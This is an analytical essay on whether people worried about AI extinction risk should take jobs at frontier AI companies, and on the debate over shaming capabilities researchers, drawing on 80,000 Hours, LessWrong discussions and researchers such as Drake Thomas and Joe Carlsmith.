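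Influence inside the company is the hardest benefit to measure, though Expert 11 tried. Expert 11 believed that survival depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith. Expert 11 thought an employee would contribute significantly by honestly lowering, by 1%, one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too little to justify working on capabilities, and 10% would be more than enough. No employee could measure such a change, and Expert 11 partly conceded this by advising people who don't trust their own reading of social situations to stay out of capabilities research. Expert 4 would take a job for its influence only if it were very senior.

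### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Many applicants hope to avoid advancing capabilities by working on safety. Whether this works is disputed, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. 80,000 Hours says it has made models easier to control, but acknowledges that it has arguably sped up the whole field.

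Expert 6 answered that such training makes a model more useful without much improving its understanding of the world, and that many people see this understanding as the main source of danger. Expert 8 thought the distinction was often too fuzzy to guide decisions. Research on robustness or on how models work internally could help with both safety and capabilities, and even a pure improvement in safety could do damage if it hid a warning sign or led a company to release something it would otherwise have held back.

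Expert 9 said that promising alignment work often advances capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. Expert 8 expected important safety ideas to come from areas that people now call capabilities, and pointed out that safety researchers had once treated the study of models' inner workings as marginal. That history supports Expert 8's view, but it doesn't help an applicant much, since almost any capabilities project might turn out to be useful for safety one day.

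In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that researchers could settle the matter by measuring a new technique's effects on safety and on general performance separately. The participant also challenged others to name a major advance that had depended on understanding models' inner workings. Someone suggested "Hyena Hierarchy", which cites that kind of research and presents a design meant to let models handle much longer texts. The test is useful for a single technique, but it misses commercial effects, because a method could leave every performance score unchanged and still bring in customers, whose money pays for the next model.

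### Drift on the job

Experts 1 and 4 worried about what the job would do to the person who took it. Expert 1, who had seen capabilities staff come to believe that alignment would be fairly easy, told readers to always assume that their surroundings affect them. Expert 1 also warned that someone might stay in a comfortable job, keep getting promoted and never do the safety work they had planned.

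Expert 4 imagined someone who goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to appreciate the systems they build. This person ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 would not have been surprised to hear of a real case, and advised keeping friends who worry about extinction and continuing to read about it.

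Drift like this is a rival explanation to hardening because it can happen without an accusation. Drift should be gradual, whereas blame should produce a change after an accusation, even in people who work alone. The two could also act together. An employee may stop seeing the worried friends who protect them from drift if those friends start calling the employee's work evil. That would be an indirect kind of hardening, though none of the experts described such a case.

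Staff at 80,000 Hours took the warning seriously but did not fully accept it. In the June 2023 version of the career review, they thought drift was becoming less of a problem because the leading companies were increasingly concerned about the risks. In the 2024 version, they considered a complete reversal of someone's views unlikely for a similar reason, and noted that colleagues may also change a person's mind with good arguments. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that people become more like those they work with, and suggested they write down in advance what would make them leave.

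Todd also said that most people who disagree with a company's mission quit within a couple of years, and that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. Expert 4's story doesn't predict this. These people evidently kept their worries, so their departures suggest a selection effect rather than drift.

### A request to stop

In 2023 Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted a request on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the danger from AI. Soares called advancing the frontier of capabilities highly antisocial and asked everyone doing it directly, for its own sake, to stop. Soares suggested other work that would be just as much fun, such as figuring out why modern AI systems work as well as they do. Soares still thought it imperative to build AGI eventually, and exempted alignment researchers who occasionally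 advance capabilities as a side effect they regret.

One reader replied that the exemption made the request pointless, because everyone likely to see it would consider themselves exempt. Someone else pointed out that many people think advancing capabilities is good and could find the post through a search engine. A third thought the request would still have some effect, even though the exemption gave researchers a convenient excuse. Another asked what good the request could do while China existed.

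A job hunter outside the United States, who wanted to work on safety but was struggling to get hired, asked which jobs the request covered. It clearly ruled out working on GPT-5 at OpenAI, but the job hunter was unsure about building OpenAI's website, working on infrastructure at a smaller company such as Cohere, joining a hedge fund that invests in AI, or taking a job at Google unrelated to AI. The answer was to build applications of existing models and to avoid even website or infrastructure work at a company pushing the frontier. The request had reached someone who already wanted to avoid doing harm and needed to know which jobs would cause it.

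The later post for software engineers answers "No" to everyone who asks about working at a frontier company. It says that, by default, joining capabilities research is likely to be one of the worst mistakes a person can make. It also advises against safety roles, because the company will use whatever it can to make its models more powerful. The post grants that Anthropic and DeepMind have done landmark safety research, but argues that one more researcher won't much improve the odds.

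The post also considers taking a job in the hope of becoming a whistleblower. A new employee is unlikely to see the most sensitive information and can probably raise the alarm only once. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, which could tempt the employee to keep waiting. These are good reasons not to take a job only for the chance to blow the whistle. They are weaker reasons against having some worried people inside, because a company where nobody is willing to speak up is worse. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that he found it "pretty scary" to imagine no safety-minded people at any of the top companies.

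### The quarrel over job listings

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which led some advocates to accuse the advisers themselves of doing harm. In 2023 it listed an IT support job at OpenAI and a prompt engineering job at Anthropic, among others. In May 2023, a critic named Remmelt complained to the staff by email and got one listing removed. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours still defended listing such jobs, saying that even a non-safety role could be the best step for some readers, according to a reply to Barnes in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*.

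Mowshowitz raised his objection on the organisation's own podcast. He accepted people taking real safety jobs after checking what the company was doing. But he called building the most dangerous systems to gain experience or influence an "indefensible and insane" position for anyone who shared his view of the risk. He said people who did such work were doing a bad thing, but that this didn't make them bad people, since they presumably saw the world differently. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that other advisers he respected thought it insane *not* to take almost any role at these companies.

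In spring 2024, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, and the public learned that it had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. That July, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that effective altruists should stop giving the company free help with recruiting. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but only if they had a clear plan and were unusually resistant to social pressure. When asked how unusual they had to be, Raemon said about the 99.5th percentile of effective altruists, and doubted that such people found jobs through a public board.

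One commenter replied that anyone who turned down these jobs would be replaced, probably by someone who cared less about safety. Another objected to the listings because OpenAI is so well known that learning about its vacancies only from 80,000 Hours is a sign that someone won't contribute much to safety there. This is a strong point about research jobs, but a third commenter thought that a security specialist might not think of applying without a listing.

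Conor Barnes, who manages the board, had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, and agreed that it had been manipulative. By then the only OpenAI jobs on the board were in security or directly on safety, and Barnes didn't regard listing a role as endorsing the company. Over the following weeks the staff rewrote the note beside OpenAI's vacancies, first to say that they didn't necessarily recommend its other jobs, and then to mention concerns about how it treated employees. Barnes thanked Raemon for prompting some of the changes. Remmelt was less impressed, because the staff had tightened the listings only after OpenAI's safety team fell apart.

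Unlike most of the accused, 80,000 Hours published its views both before and after it was blamed. In June 2023 it wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but by August 2024 its review listed concerns about OpenAI. Blame explains only part of this move towards its critics. Koehler (2024) writes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the organisation decided to update the review in May, before Raemon's post, because of the events of the previous year. The staff had also accepted the danger of extinction from the start, so they didn't have to change their minds about it to agree with Raemon about OpenAI.

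### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours still concludes in its review that "it's complicated". It thinks that, while nobody knows how to build transformative AI safely, it is pretty reasonable to avoid work that mainly brings it closer. But it also says that some roles at frontier companies are probably among the most valuable jobs in the world, especially in alignment, information security and policies for releasing models safely.

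It now recommends avoiding most other jobs there, including design, sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good. The 2023 version attached a similar condition to a shorter list, mostly technical work on training large models, marketing and fundraising. The exception is easy to claim, since applicants who want a job have a motive to think well of the company. Todd seems aware of this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it is convenient to find that your most valuable option is a highly paid job at a famous company, and he urged people to question their motives. He thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who expect one and see little hope in alignment research want an indefinite pause, and think working at the companies is useless or harmful.

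The job board has also become stricter about harm. In a later exchange with Miller, who considers AI companies perhaps the most dangerous organisations in history, Barnes said that the board doesn't post capabilities roles at frontier companies. It also wouldn't post a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". But critics have not got every job board to drop OpenAI. In June 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a separate board from the one Barnes manages, advertised a $325,000 job at OpenAI forecasting catastrophic risks from its models.

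In July, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because recent progress had made work on AI look much more important. The organisation has also begun to address people who already work at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and offers them free advice. It gives examples of OpenAI staff who raised concerns or moved to safety work elsewhere, but doesn't suggest that employees did anything wrong by taking their jobs.

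## The argument over shaming capabilities researchers

In 2022 and 2023, advocates who shared 80,000 Hours' fears about AI argued over whether to shame the people building it. Few people had tried this, so both sides were mostly predicting how researchers would react. Later events can partly test those predictions.

### Shame hits the careful companies first

Readers kept asking Scott Alexander, the blogger who had collected researchers' views of the risk in 2015, why people who feared AI might end the world didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander (2022) imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one community whose members go to the same parties. He thought the AI field was like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest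 capabilities companies.

He had mild hostility in mind. People might "glare a little" at a friend who goes into capabilities research, where they would once have got excited about the new project, or they might campaign for burdensome regulation. He ruled out anything violent or illegal.

Alexander expected a shaming campaign to do the most damage to the companies "most capable of feeling shame". In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which people worried about AI had helped found and which still took those people's arguments seriously. If these companies slowed down, or their employees grumbled and quit, less careful rivals such as Facebook would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a choice between 2030 and 2060 would be very different,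 because 30 extra years might transform alignment research. His objection therefore depends on shaming causing only a short delay.

He also thought that researchers outside the safety movement, most of whom were students, academics or open-source developers, were neutral or positive about safety. He said a campaign against AI research might lead them to see safety advocates "the way that Texas oilmen think of environmentalists", as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. Advocates might still persuade a few to work on safety, but it would be harder. The companies might also stop funding safety teams and stop giving them access to the latest models.

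People soon treated the essay as a case against any slowing of AI. In March 2023 Alexander complained about this in *Open Thread 268*, writing that he was "not against it" and had only wanted to explain the state of the discussion, because people kept calling for a slowdown without saying how. His forecasts are therefore better read as objections a campaign would have to answer than as his settled view of what would happen.

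One reply, also called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, questions whether the oil comparison fits. It says safety and capabilities researchers both want a technological utopia built with AGI and disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be, whereas most environmentalists don't want a future built on oil. A closer match would be people who work on cleaner coal or safer pipelines, and it would not be surprising if one of them later founded a fracking company.

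If that is right, a capabilities researcher may find an accusation easier to take seriously from a safety researcher, who has similar hopes, than from an outsider. The accusation may also hurt more. Members of the public often don't want the utopia, so a researcher they denounce is closer to the position of Alexander's oilman.

### Grace and the word "defection"

Alexander had asked whether the safety community should keep its alliance with the companies or "turn against them". Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected to this framing in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that asking for caution doesn't betray researchers, who presumably don't want to destroy the world either. In her survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. She also argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone, so advocates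 who ask them to slow down aren't breaking any bargain.

Grace conceded that people in charge of capabilities work might react badly, but argued that advocates should describe this as "we might get punished", because "defection" implies that they would be acting dishonourably. Grace also feared that the word makes the reaction worse. If a man describes every evening with friends as cheating on his partner, the partner may reasonably feel hurt, although seeing friends is innocent. Researchers who hear advocates talk about defecting may likewise conclude that the advocates see their own actions as a betrayal.

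This is a good argument about whether researchers *should* feel betrayed, but it is weaker as a prediction of whether they will. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still resent a stranger who wants their project stopped, particularly if they think their own work makes things safer. Grace quotes a blunter prediction by Steven Byrnes that trying to slow AI through regulation would make researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Byrnes offered no more evidence than Grace did.

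Grace also used simple games to question the idea of a race behind Alexander's worry about Facebook. In the first, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds gives up 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then added a 50% chance that both players lose everything, worth 10 units each, if anyone builds.

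| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

With these average payoffs, your best choice is to copy the rival. With the same stakes, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%. Grace used these made-up numbers to show that a race isn't inevitable.

Companies act on their own estimates of the danger. One whose leaders think the danger is close to zero will keep building when a careful rival stops, even if the true danger is high. Alexander chose Facebook as his example partly because Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

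Another of Grace's models includes that kind of rival, which puts everything into capabilities. In this model, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful player still does best by putting everything into safety, because half of the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival. That share is an assumption, and a company that ignores safety research would benefit much less. But if some of the benefit carries over, a researcher who leaves a careful company to work on safety may still help make AI safer at the companies that pull ahead.

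Grace's essay includes public reproof and stigma in a long list of ways to slow AI, alongside shared safety rules and limits on computing power, but does not set out to defend shaming in particular. Grace also pointed out that the safety community needn't be the one to do the shaming. If plenty of other people have reasons to object to AI, they can object without betraying any alliance. Researchers might not notice the difference, though, since they may hear much the same warning from both groups.

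### Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo described two ways the safety community could develop. In the one he hoped for, the community knows more about the most advanced AI systems than anyone else. The brightest young researchers come to talk about the models, as early computer hackers sought each other out. Along the way, they absorb the main ideas about alignment. When the public eventually demands regulation, governments can hire from a large pool of competent people who take the risks seriously.

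In the other future, the movement comes to resemble environmentalism. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most competent ones, who get insults like the one Ngo's friend received. Some members hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because it feels like contributing to the problem. Advocates obstruct useful alignment research for fear that it will speed up AI, just as environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. The resulting regulations are full of loopholes because advocates care more about making a statement than about the details.

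Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both futures. One critic thought his argument relied mostly on that exaggeration, and showed how easily the hopeful and gloomy moods could be swapped. In the critic's version, the friendly technical community makes interesting progress, but too slowly to prevent a disaster, and draws talented people into capabilities work. The activists build a broad coalition and win national laws and international cooperation. Ngo agreed that he was appealing to intuition, and said that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. He thought the real disagreement was about culture. Another critic rejected the choice between the two futures, arguing that people could accept whatever activists got right and ignore the rest.

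Others brought up Ngo's employer. One reader asked him to highlight his conflict of interest, and within an hour he had added a note that he worked at OpenAI. A later critic said he needed to consider how companies use safety research for marketing, especially since he worked at one. Ngo's job doesn't show that he was wrong, but it matters more here than it would in a technical argument, because readers can't check a forecast about a movement's mood and have to rely on his judgement.

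The environmental comparison also annoyed a commenter who had organised school climate strikes and remembered activists and scientists being united and supporting one another. Ngo answered that capabilities researchers correspond to the oil industry, not to climate scientists. He expected that an oil executive who turned up wanting to learn how to cut emissions would get a cold reception. Another commenter believed that radical climate protest draws ordinary people towards the cause rather than putting them off. Even if that is true, a campaign that wins over the public could still make enemies of the people it accuses, as Ngo feared.

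### Miller's forecast of a backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought stigma would work even without researchers' goodwill. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (Miller, 2023) answered a contest question about the chance of AGI by 2043. Miller thought most forecasters considered how hard AGI was to build but assumed that money and talent would keep arriving. He argued that both could dwindle if the public came to see AI as evil.

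He expected the anger to start with visible harms, such as white-collar unemployment, sexual deepfakes and murders by drone. The stigma would then spread from AI researchers to anyone who dealt with them. Investors would sell, suppliers would withdraw, and governments would find it easier to pass laws against work that most voters already condemned. Researchers would become "undateable as mates, repulsive as friends, and shameful to family members". Their landlords would turn them away, and their neighbours might report them to the authorities.

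Miller thought AI researchers would be unusually easy to drive out, because they were used to being admired and had little experience of being hated. They could also find well-paid work elsewhere, such as in gaming or cybersecurity. He predicted that if their job became as disreputable as being a white nationalist, researchers "sensitive to social pressure" would largely abandon the field.

In 2023 Miller predicted the backlash without taking a position on whether it would be good. He said he would probably argue later that it might be a good strategy, and he did so in his plea to stigmatise AGI researchers as evil. He expected human instincts for ostracism to be very effective, but was unsure whether anyone could organise them across billions of people.

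### Did stigma slow other fields?

Miller's main evidence was research fields that he said political hostility had crushed, including intelligence research, behaviour genetics and his own field, evolutionary psychology. He said each had promised huge benefits to society when it began. He had first-hand experience of one of these fields, but he did not estimate how many researchers left, how much funding disappeared or what the fields would otherwise have discovered. Someone who thinks those fields made weak claims could attribute their slow growth to that rather than to stigma.

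AI's commercial value also weakens the comparison. Grace agreed that stigma had slowed research into intelligence, but found it less clear what economic value was lost. Such fields depend heavily on universities, grants and journals, which lose little by shutting people out, whereas AI companies sell products. When a reader raised the enormous benefits that people expect from AGI, Miller called them "highly speculative" and said that a stigmatised technology loses its reputation for being useful. That may be true of AGI, but it is less plausible for software that customers already pay to use.

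Human cloning is a better comparison, because it had possible commercial uses and governments banned it after the public recoiled from it. The reader who suggested it still thought cloning was very different from AI, because cloning experiments are harder to hide and the technology is specialised, with uncertain benefits, while the whole economy needs computers. The reader also said that "doing AI" isn't nearly as well defined as "using human stem cells".

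This last objection is a serious problem for Miller's plan. He wants to stop people who are trying to build AGI, but most of the outrages he expects would come from narrower systems. Angry parents might turn on the developer of a sexual chatbot, or on anyone whose job title includes AI, and ignore a researcher who finds a better way to train frontier models. Another reader similarly predicted that outrage would fail to produce the globally coordinated measures needed, partly because most of the danger lies elsewhere. Advocates could make the target clearer by aiming only at frontier companies, but they would then have to teach the public a distinction that people in the field argue about.

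A third reader expected at least one country to treat safe AGI as a matter of national security. Miller replied in 2023 that the United States was the only significant competitor at the time, a claim that is harder to defend now.

People worried about extinction also disagreed about the psychology of shaming. One of Grace's readers recalled suggesting in 2021 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger, that making dangerous research "really cringe" would help. As far as the reader could remember, Yudkowsky answered that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reader had since come to disagree, because genetically engineering people is embarrassing in our society but might have been exciting in a slightly different one. The example shows that a line of research can lose its glamour, but not that campaigners can cause this in a field that is already glamorous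 and well paid.

### Exits, belief and willingness to talk

The four forecasts are partly about different things, and they have different implications for researchers.

| | Exits | Belief in the risk | Willingness to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Mostly from the more careful companies | Advocates persuade fewer researchers | Falls, and safety teams may lose access |
| Ngo | Skilled people avoid safety circles | No direct forecast | Falls |
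| Grace | Broad condemnation affects job choices | Many already accept a real risk | May fall, especially after talk of "defection" |
| Miller | Most people sensitive to stigma leave AI | Need not change | No direct forecast |

None of them predicts that a researcher who estimates a 10% chance of extinction will lower that estimate to 5% after being insulted. Alexander comes closest in suggesting that hostility makes neutral researchers harder to persuade, which would be hardening even if no one's estimate fell. Ngo's forecast could come true without any hardening, since people can avoid a community they dislike and still believe its claims about AI.

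Miller's forecast could also come true without anyone changing their mind. A researcher might leave for a games company because her parents have stopped calling, while still thinking AI is safe. One of Miller's readers thought that moral concern was already slowing AI, because many bright people would be building it if they didn't expect it to cause extinction. These people stay away because they believe the warnings, and might have done so even if nobody had ever shamed a researcher. To test Miller's forecast, someone would need to ask people why they left or never applied, and look at where they went instead.

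Stigma could drive many researchers out and still leave those building AI less worried about its risks, if the worried are more likely to leave and anger hardens those who stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers put the risk at 10% and another 50 put it at 2%, for an average of 6%. If a campaign drives out 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, the average among the remaining 50 is 3.6%, although no one has changed their mind. If anger at the campaign then leads those who stay to halve their estimates, the average falls to 1.8%.

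Miller says that the researchers who remain in the stigmatised fields he describes have become "self-selected for orneriness, disagreeableness" and courage, and have learned ways of coping. He uses this to show how soft AI researchers are by comparison. But if his shaming campaign worked, the people left in AI would probably resemble those researchers. He doesn't suggest that decades of hostility persuaded those researchers that their critics were right.

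The value of getting researchers to quit depends on who leaves. If half of one frontier company's staff leave and a rival hires them, progress may hardly slow. If they leave AI altogether and few people apply to replace them, it might slow a great deal, and an advocate of shaming could reasonably think that worth some hardening of attitudes among those who stay. Alexander is more pessimistic and expects the worried employees to leave first and the work to pass to companies that never cared what the accusers thought.

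Later resignations can test parts of this argument, but Alexander would expect most of them at companies with a strong safety culture. So would someone who thinks shame has no effect, because those companies hired the most worried people to begin with. Miller's forecast will take longer to judge, since he gave the backlash until 2043 to take effect.

In a discussion of his essay, Miller also hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that anyone physically hurt researchers or business leaders. Another participant doubted that anyone could calibrate the stigma. A public campaign can't be adjusted for each researcher, so one strong enough to move people who don't mind being hated would be just as harsh on their more anxious colleagues.

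## An Anthropic researcher's answer to the charge of evil

In 2022 and 2023, advocates who argued about shaming mostly had to guess how researchers would react. In the summer of 2025, a few of the accused researchers replied in the comments under an essay by Nate Soares, who had earlier asked capabilities researchers to stop.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people who think AI could kill everyone to say so plainly, even if they work in politics. At one dinner with an elected official, Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years. Soares added in a footnote that this kind of courage means naming the problem,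 which people can do politely.

Geoffrey Miller, who in 2023 had predicted a moral backlash against AI, wanted advocates to condemn people as well as describe the danger. He argued that anyone who warns of a threat to everyone's children but won't denounce those responsible doesn't seem to believe the warning. He counted the companies' safety staff among those responsible and dismissed their work as public relations. He would accept the accused back after months of shame and ostracism if they blew the whistle on their employers and joined the fight against superintelligence.

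### Thomas's reply

Drake Thomas, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, called this "a pretty unhelpful frame". He had joined the company's pretraining team by October 2024, after doing independent alignment research and working in finance. He was familiar with the arguments about extinction, and he knew the people Miller wanted to shame.

The researcher wrote that most staff at AI companies fall somewhere between people of ordinary character, who tell themselves a vague story about doing good, and deeply principled people trying hard to improve the world. He argued that calling them evil doesn't help anyone predict what they will do, and will seem disingenuous to anyone who has met them. He thought the world would be much safer if only evil people could end it. He allowed a few exceptions, naming only the head of a rival company.

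Thomas would reserve blame for specific breaches of principle, such as companies going back on commitments, people taking jobs that violate principles they have expressed, and people misstating their beliefs to win favour. He also thought it fine to tell staff that their work is harmful and that they should quit or become whistleblowers. But he argued that people don't usually break a moral rule just by taking a job at an AI company, because they don't expect it to do the harm Miller expects.

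He said he worked on capabilities at Anthropic because he thought this reduced existential risk on balance, but he saw about a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". He thought that capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

Thomas can't defend himself with his own argument about people who don't expect harm, because he sees a one-in-four chance of it. The argument might excuse a colleague who considers extinction science fiction, but Thomas has to show that his work does more good than harm.

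His point about prediction is more convincing, at least for Anthropic. If most of the staff were evil, they would presumably tolerate leaders who secretly put profit before safety. Thomas later called such a conspiracy extremely implausible, partly because many of his colleagues had quit OpenAI in protest over that kind of behaviour. He expected more ordinary failures, like leaders giving self-serving accounts of events without feeling they are deceiving anyone.

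Miller could accept all this because he wanted to use the word "evil" mainly for its social force. He told another participant that people who aren't evil get drawn into evil industries, such as the slave trade and tobacco, and that stigma is often the best way to fight those industries. Some people who described the work in very harsh terms still agreed with Thomas about the word "evil". One of them, who had protested outside AI companies, believed that most staff at the big companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but didn't want to call them evil without knowing more about their characters.

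### Ignorance and responsibility

The same person challenged the claim that staff do no wrong if they don't foresee the harm. They argued that someone who helps elect a politician who seemed principled but then causes thousands of deaths bears some responsibility for repairing the damage. So does an employee who discovers that their company has been stealing from its customers. By the same reasoning, people who work for a company that builds a doomsday machine bear some responsibility even if they didn't know what it was.

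These examples are stronger evidence that people can owe something to the victims than that those people are wicked. The campaign volunteer may have a duty to help and still be a decent person. But after an extinction there would be nobody left to help, so responsibility can only make a difference if it applies when someone takes the risk. The critic similarly argued that it is often right to hold people liable as soon as they do something with a large possible downside, whatever they intended.

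Thomas admitted he had been "a bit sloppy". He agreed that it is very reasonable to accuse people at major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance. He thought this could be a serious moral failing, and plausibly the main one among many of these employees. But he still objected to calling people evil, as if they had intended the result, when their employer's work turns out badly.

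Thomas accepted "you are negligent" as a fair charge against many people who do jobs like his, which is a large concession from someone inside the industry. He rejected "you are a bad person", and he did not say that he had been negligent himself or that he should leave.

### The tobacco comparison

Thomas had also written that working at an AI company requires less of a failure of moral character than working at a tobacco company, although AI could have much worse effects. Miller called this special pleading and replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill about 8 billion. He thought AI workers consider themselves better than tobacco workers mainly because campaigners have spent decades stigmatising tobacco but have not yet done the same to AI.

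Miller was comparing deaths that happen every year with deaths that may never happen, but even a small chance of extinction makes AI look worse than tobacco. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 80 million, or ten years of tobacco deaths. At 10%, the expected toll equals a century of tobacco deaths. Another participant thought 8 billion was far too low a figure, because extinction would also destroy humanity's whole future.

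Alongside the tobacco figures, Miller argued that AI workers can't claim ignorance, because most have heard the arguments and their own chief executives have acknowledged the danger. He conceded that a few workers might be reducing the risk, and that Thomas might be "one of the lucky few". But Ng's letters show that someone can hear the arguments without accepting them.

Thomas agreed that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one at a tobacco company. He also agreed that anyone who shared all of Miller's beliefs would show worse character by taking the AI job. But he denied that Miller could judge people's character from a death toll they don't expect, and said that people who promoted communism in the late 19th century were not unusually evil.

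He also accepted part of Miller's argument about ignorance. He wrote that in many cases staff had come across arguments that could have convinced them if they had reasoned better and spent more time on the question. He called failing to consider such arguments seriously "a stain on someone's character", but thought most people would fail in the same way.

The earlier critic answered that most people don't fail in this way, because they don't work at AI companies or have comparable power over others. Both could be right. Most people may be bad at facing unwelcome arguments about their own work, but the failure matters more in someone whose work could affect everyone. People rightly expect more care from a tired airline pilot than from a tired cyclist for the same reason.

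### A one-in-four chance of a horrible mistake

Thomas gave a probability that his work is a mistake but did not say how large the benefit or the harm would be. If the work has a 75% chance of doing an amount of good B and a 25% chance of doing an amount of harm H, it does more good than harm on average only if

0.75 × B > 0.25 × H, or B > H/3.

This calculation is generous because it assumes the work does good whenever it isn't a mistake. If there is a further 25% chance that it makes no difference, the chance of doing good falls to 50%, and B has to be more than half of H.

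If H were the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, B would have to be worth more than about 2.7 billion lives, even without counting future generations. Almost no ordinary benefit is that large, except possibly medical progress fast enough to stop people dying of old age. One participant in the discussion thought people who care only about those alive today might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction for that. Thomas did not use this argument. He thinks his work makes a catastrophe less likely, so the benefit and the harm are of the same kind.

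No single employee can cause or prevent extinction, so a more realistic calculation would use small changes in its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Thomas's work raises the chance of extinction by three in a million if it is a mistake, and lowers it by one in a million if it isn't. In expectation, the mistake would kill 24,000 people and success would save 8,000. Weighting these figures by 25% and 75% gives 6,000 lives lost and 6,000 saved, so the job would do no good on average.

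If Thomas's contribution were a tenth as large, both figures would shrink to 600 and still cancel out. Being one employee among thousands therefore doesn't make a harmful job acceptable or a good one worthless. Counting future generations doesn't change the balance either, because it multiplies the benefit and the harm by the same factor. The size of the contribution does matter when Thomas compares the job with something unrelated to extinction, such as donating a salary from finance to a malaria charity. He had considered such alternatives when he accepted the offer, but admitted he had since explored them much less, "arguably too much less".

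The answer also depends on whether 25% is about right. If the possible good is half as large as the possible harm, the job stops being worthwhile once the chance of a mistake reaches one in three, so an employee who is only slightly too optimistic could get the wrong answer. In 2024 Thomas described his reasons as a long list of pros and cons with no single crisp story behind it. The list included safety research on more powerful models, the risk of leaks to other companies and the effect on competition in the United States. The hope of beating China accounted for less than a tenth of his decision. Such a list may describe the problem honestly, but an outsider can't easily check how he weighed the items.

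Thomas admitted in later comments that his colleagues and a stable, high-status job put pressure on his judgement. He thought owning part of Anthropic had very little effect on it, and he had legally pledged half of his shares to charity. When he said he hardly noticed the money influencing what he argued for inside the company, someone pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. He agreed this was a risk.

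Colleagues who reason alike can also make the same mistake. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of people work on capabilities there because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world. If 50 people rely on that belief and it has a 25% chance of being false, there is about a 25% chance that all 50 are doing harm. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon, who had also worked on pretraining at Anthropic, came to the opposite conclusion and left the industry.

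### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith gave a much fuller defence of working at Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published that November. His job was to help shape Claude's character, not to make the model more capable, so its benefits had less direct harm to outweigh. But he also questioned the job's value, because most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey the document describing how they should behave, and improving its wording won't help with those.

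Carlsmith defends Anthropic as a whole by pointing to work that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as studying the most powerful models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation. Carlsmith thinks this work probably outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and feels worse about the state of AI when imagining it without the company. Carlsmith notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Carlsmith is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. This seriously limits the case, because halting a dangerous project or backing strict regulation could be very expensive.

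Carlsmith thought that working at Anthropic could be right even if the company did net harm, depending on the job. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so the job has to push strongly in a better direction. Carlsmith thought that some safety researchers met this test, and named Evan Hubinger as one. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger has since put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

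Carlsmith goes further than Thomas did in criticising the whole project, writing that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. In the comments on the essay about courage, Soares had imagined a developer with a similar attitude, who says nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but is building it anyway, expecting to do better than "the next guy". Soares called the statement courageous, if it was sincere, and the action "perhaps a bit cowardly".

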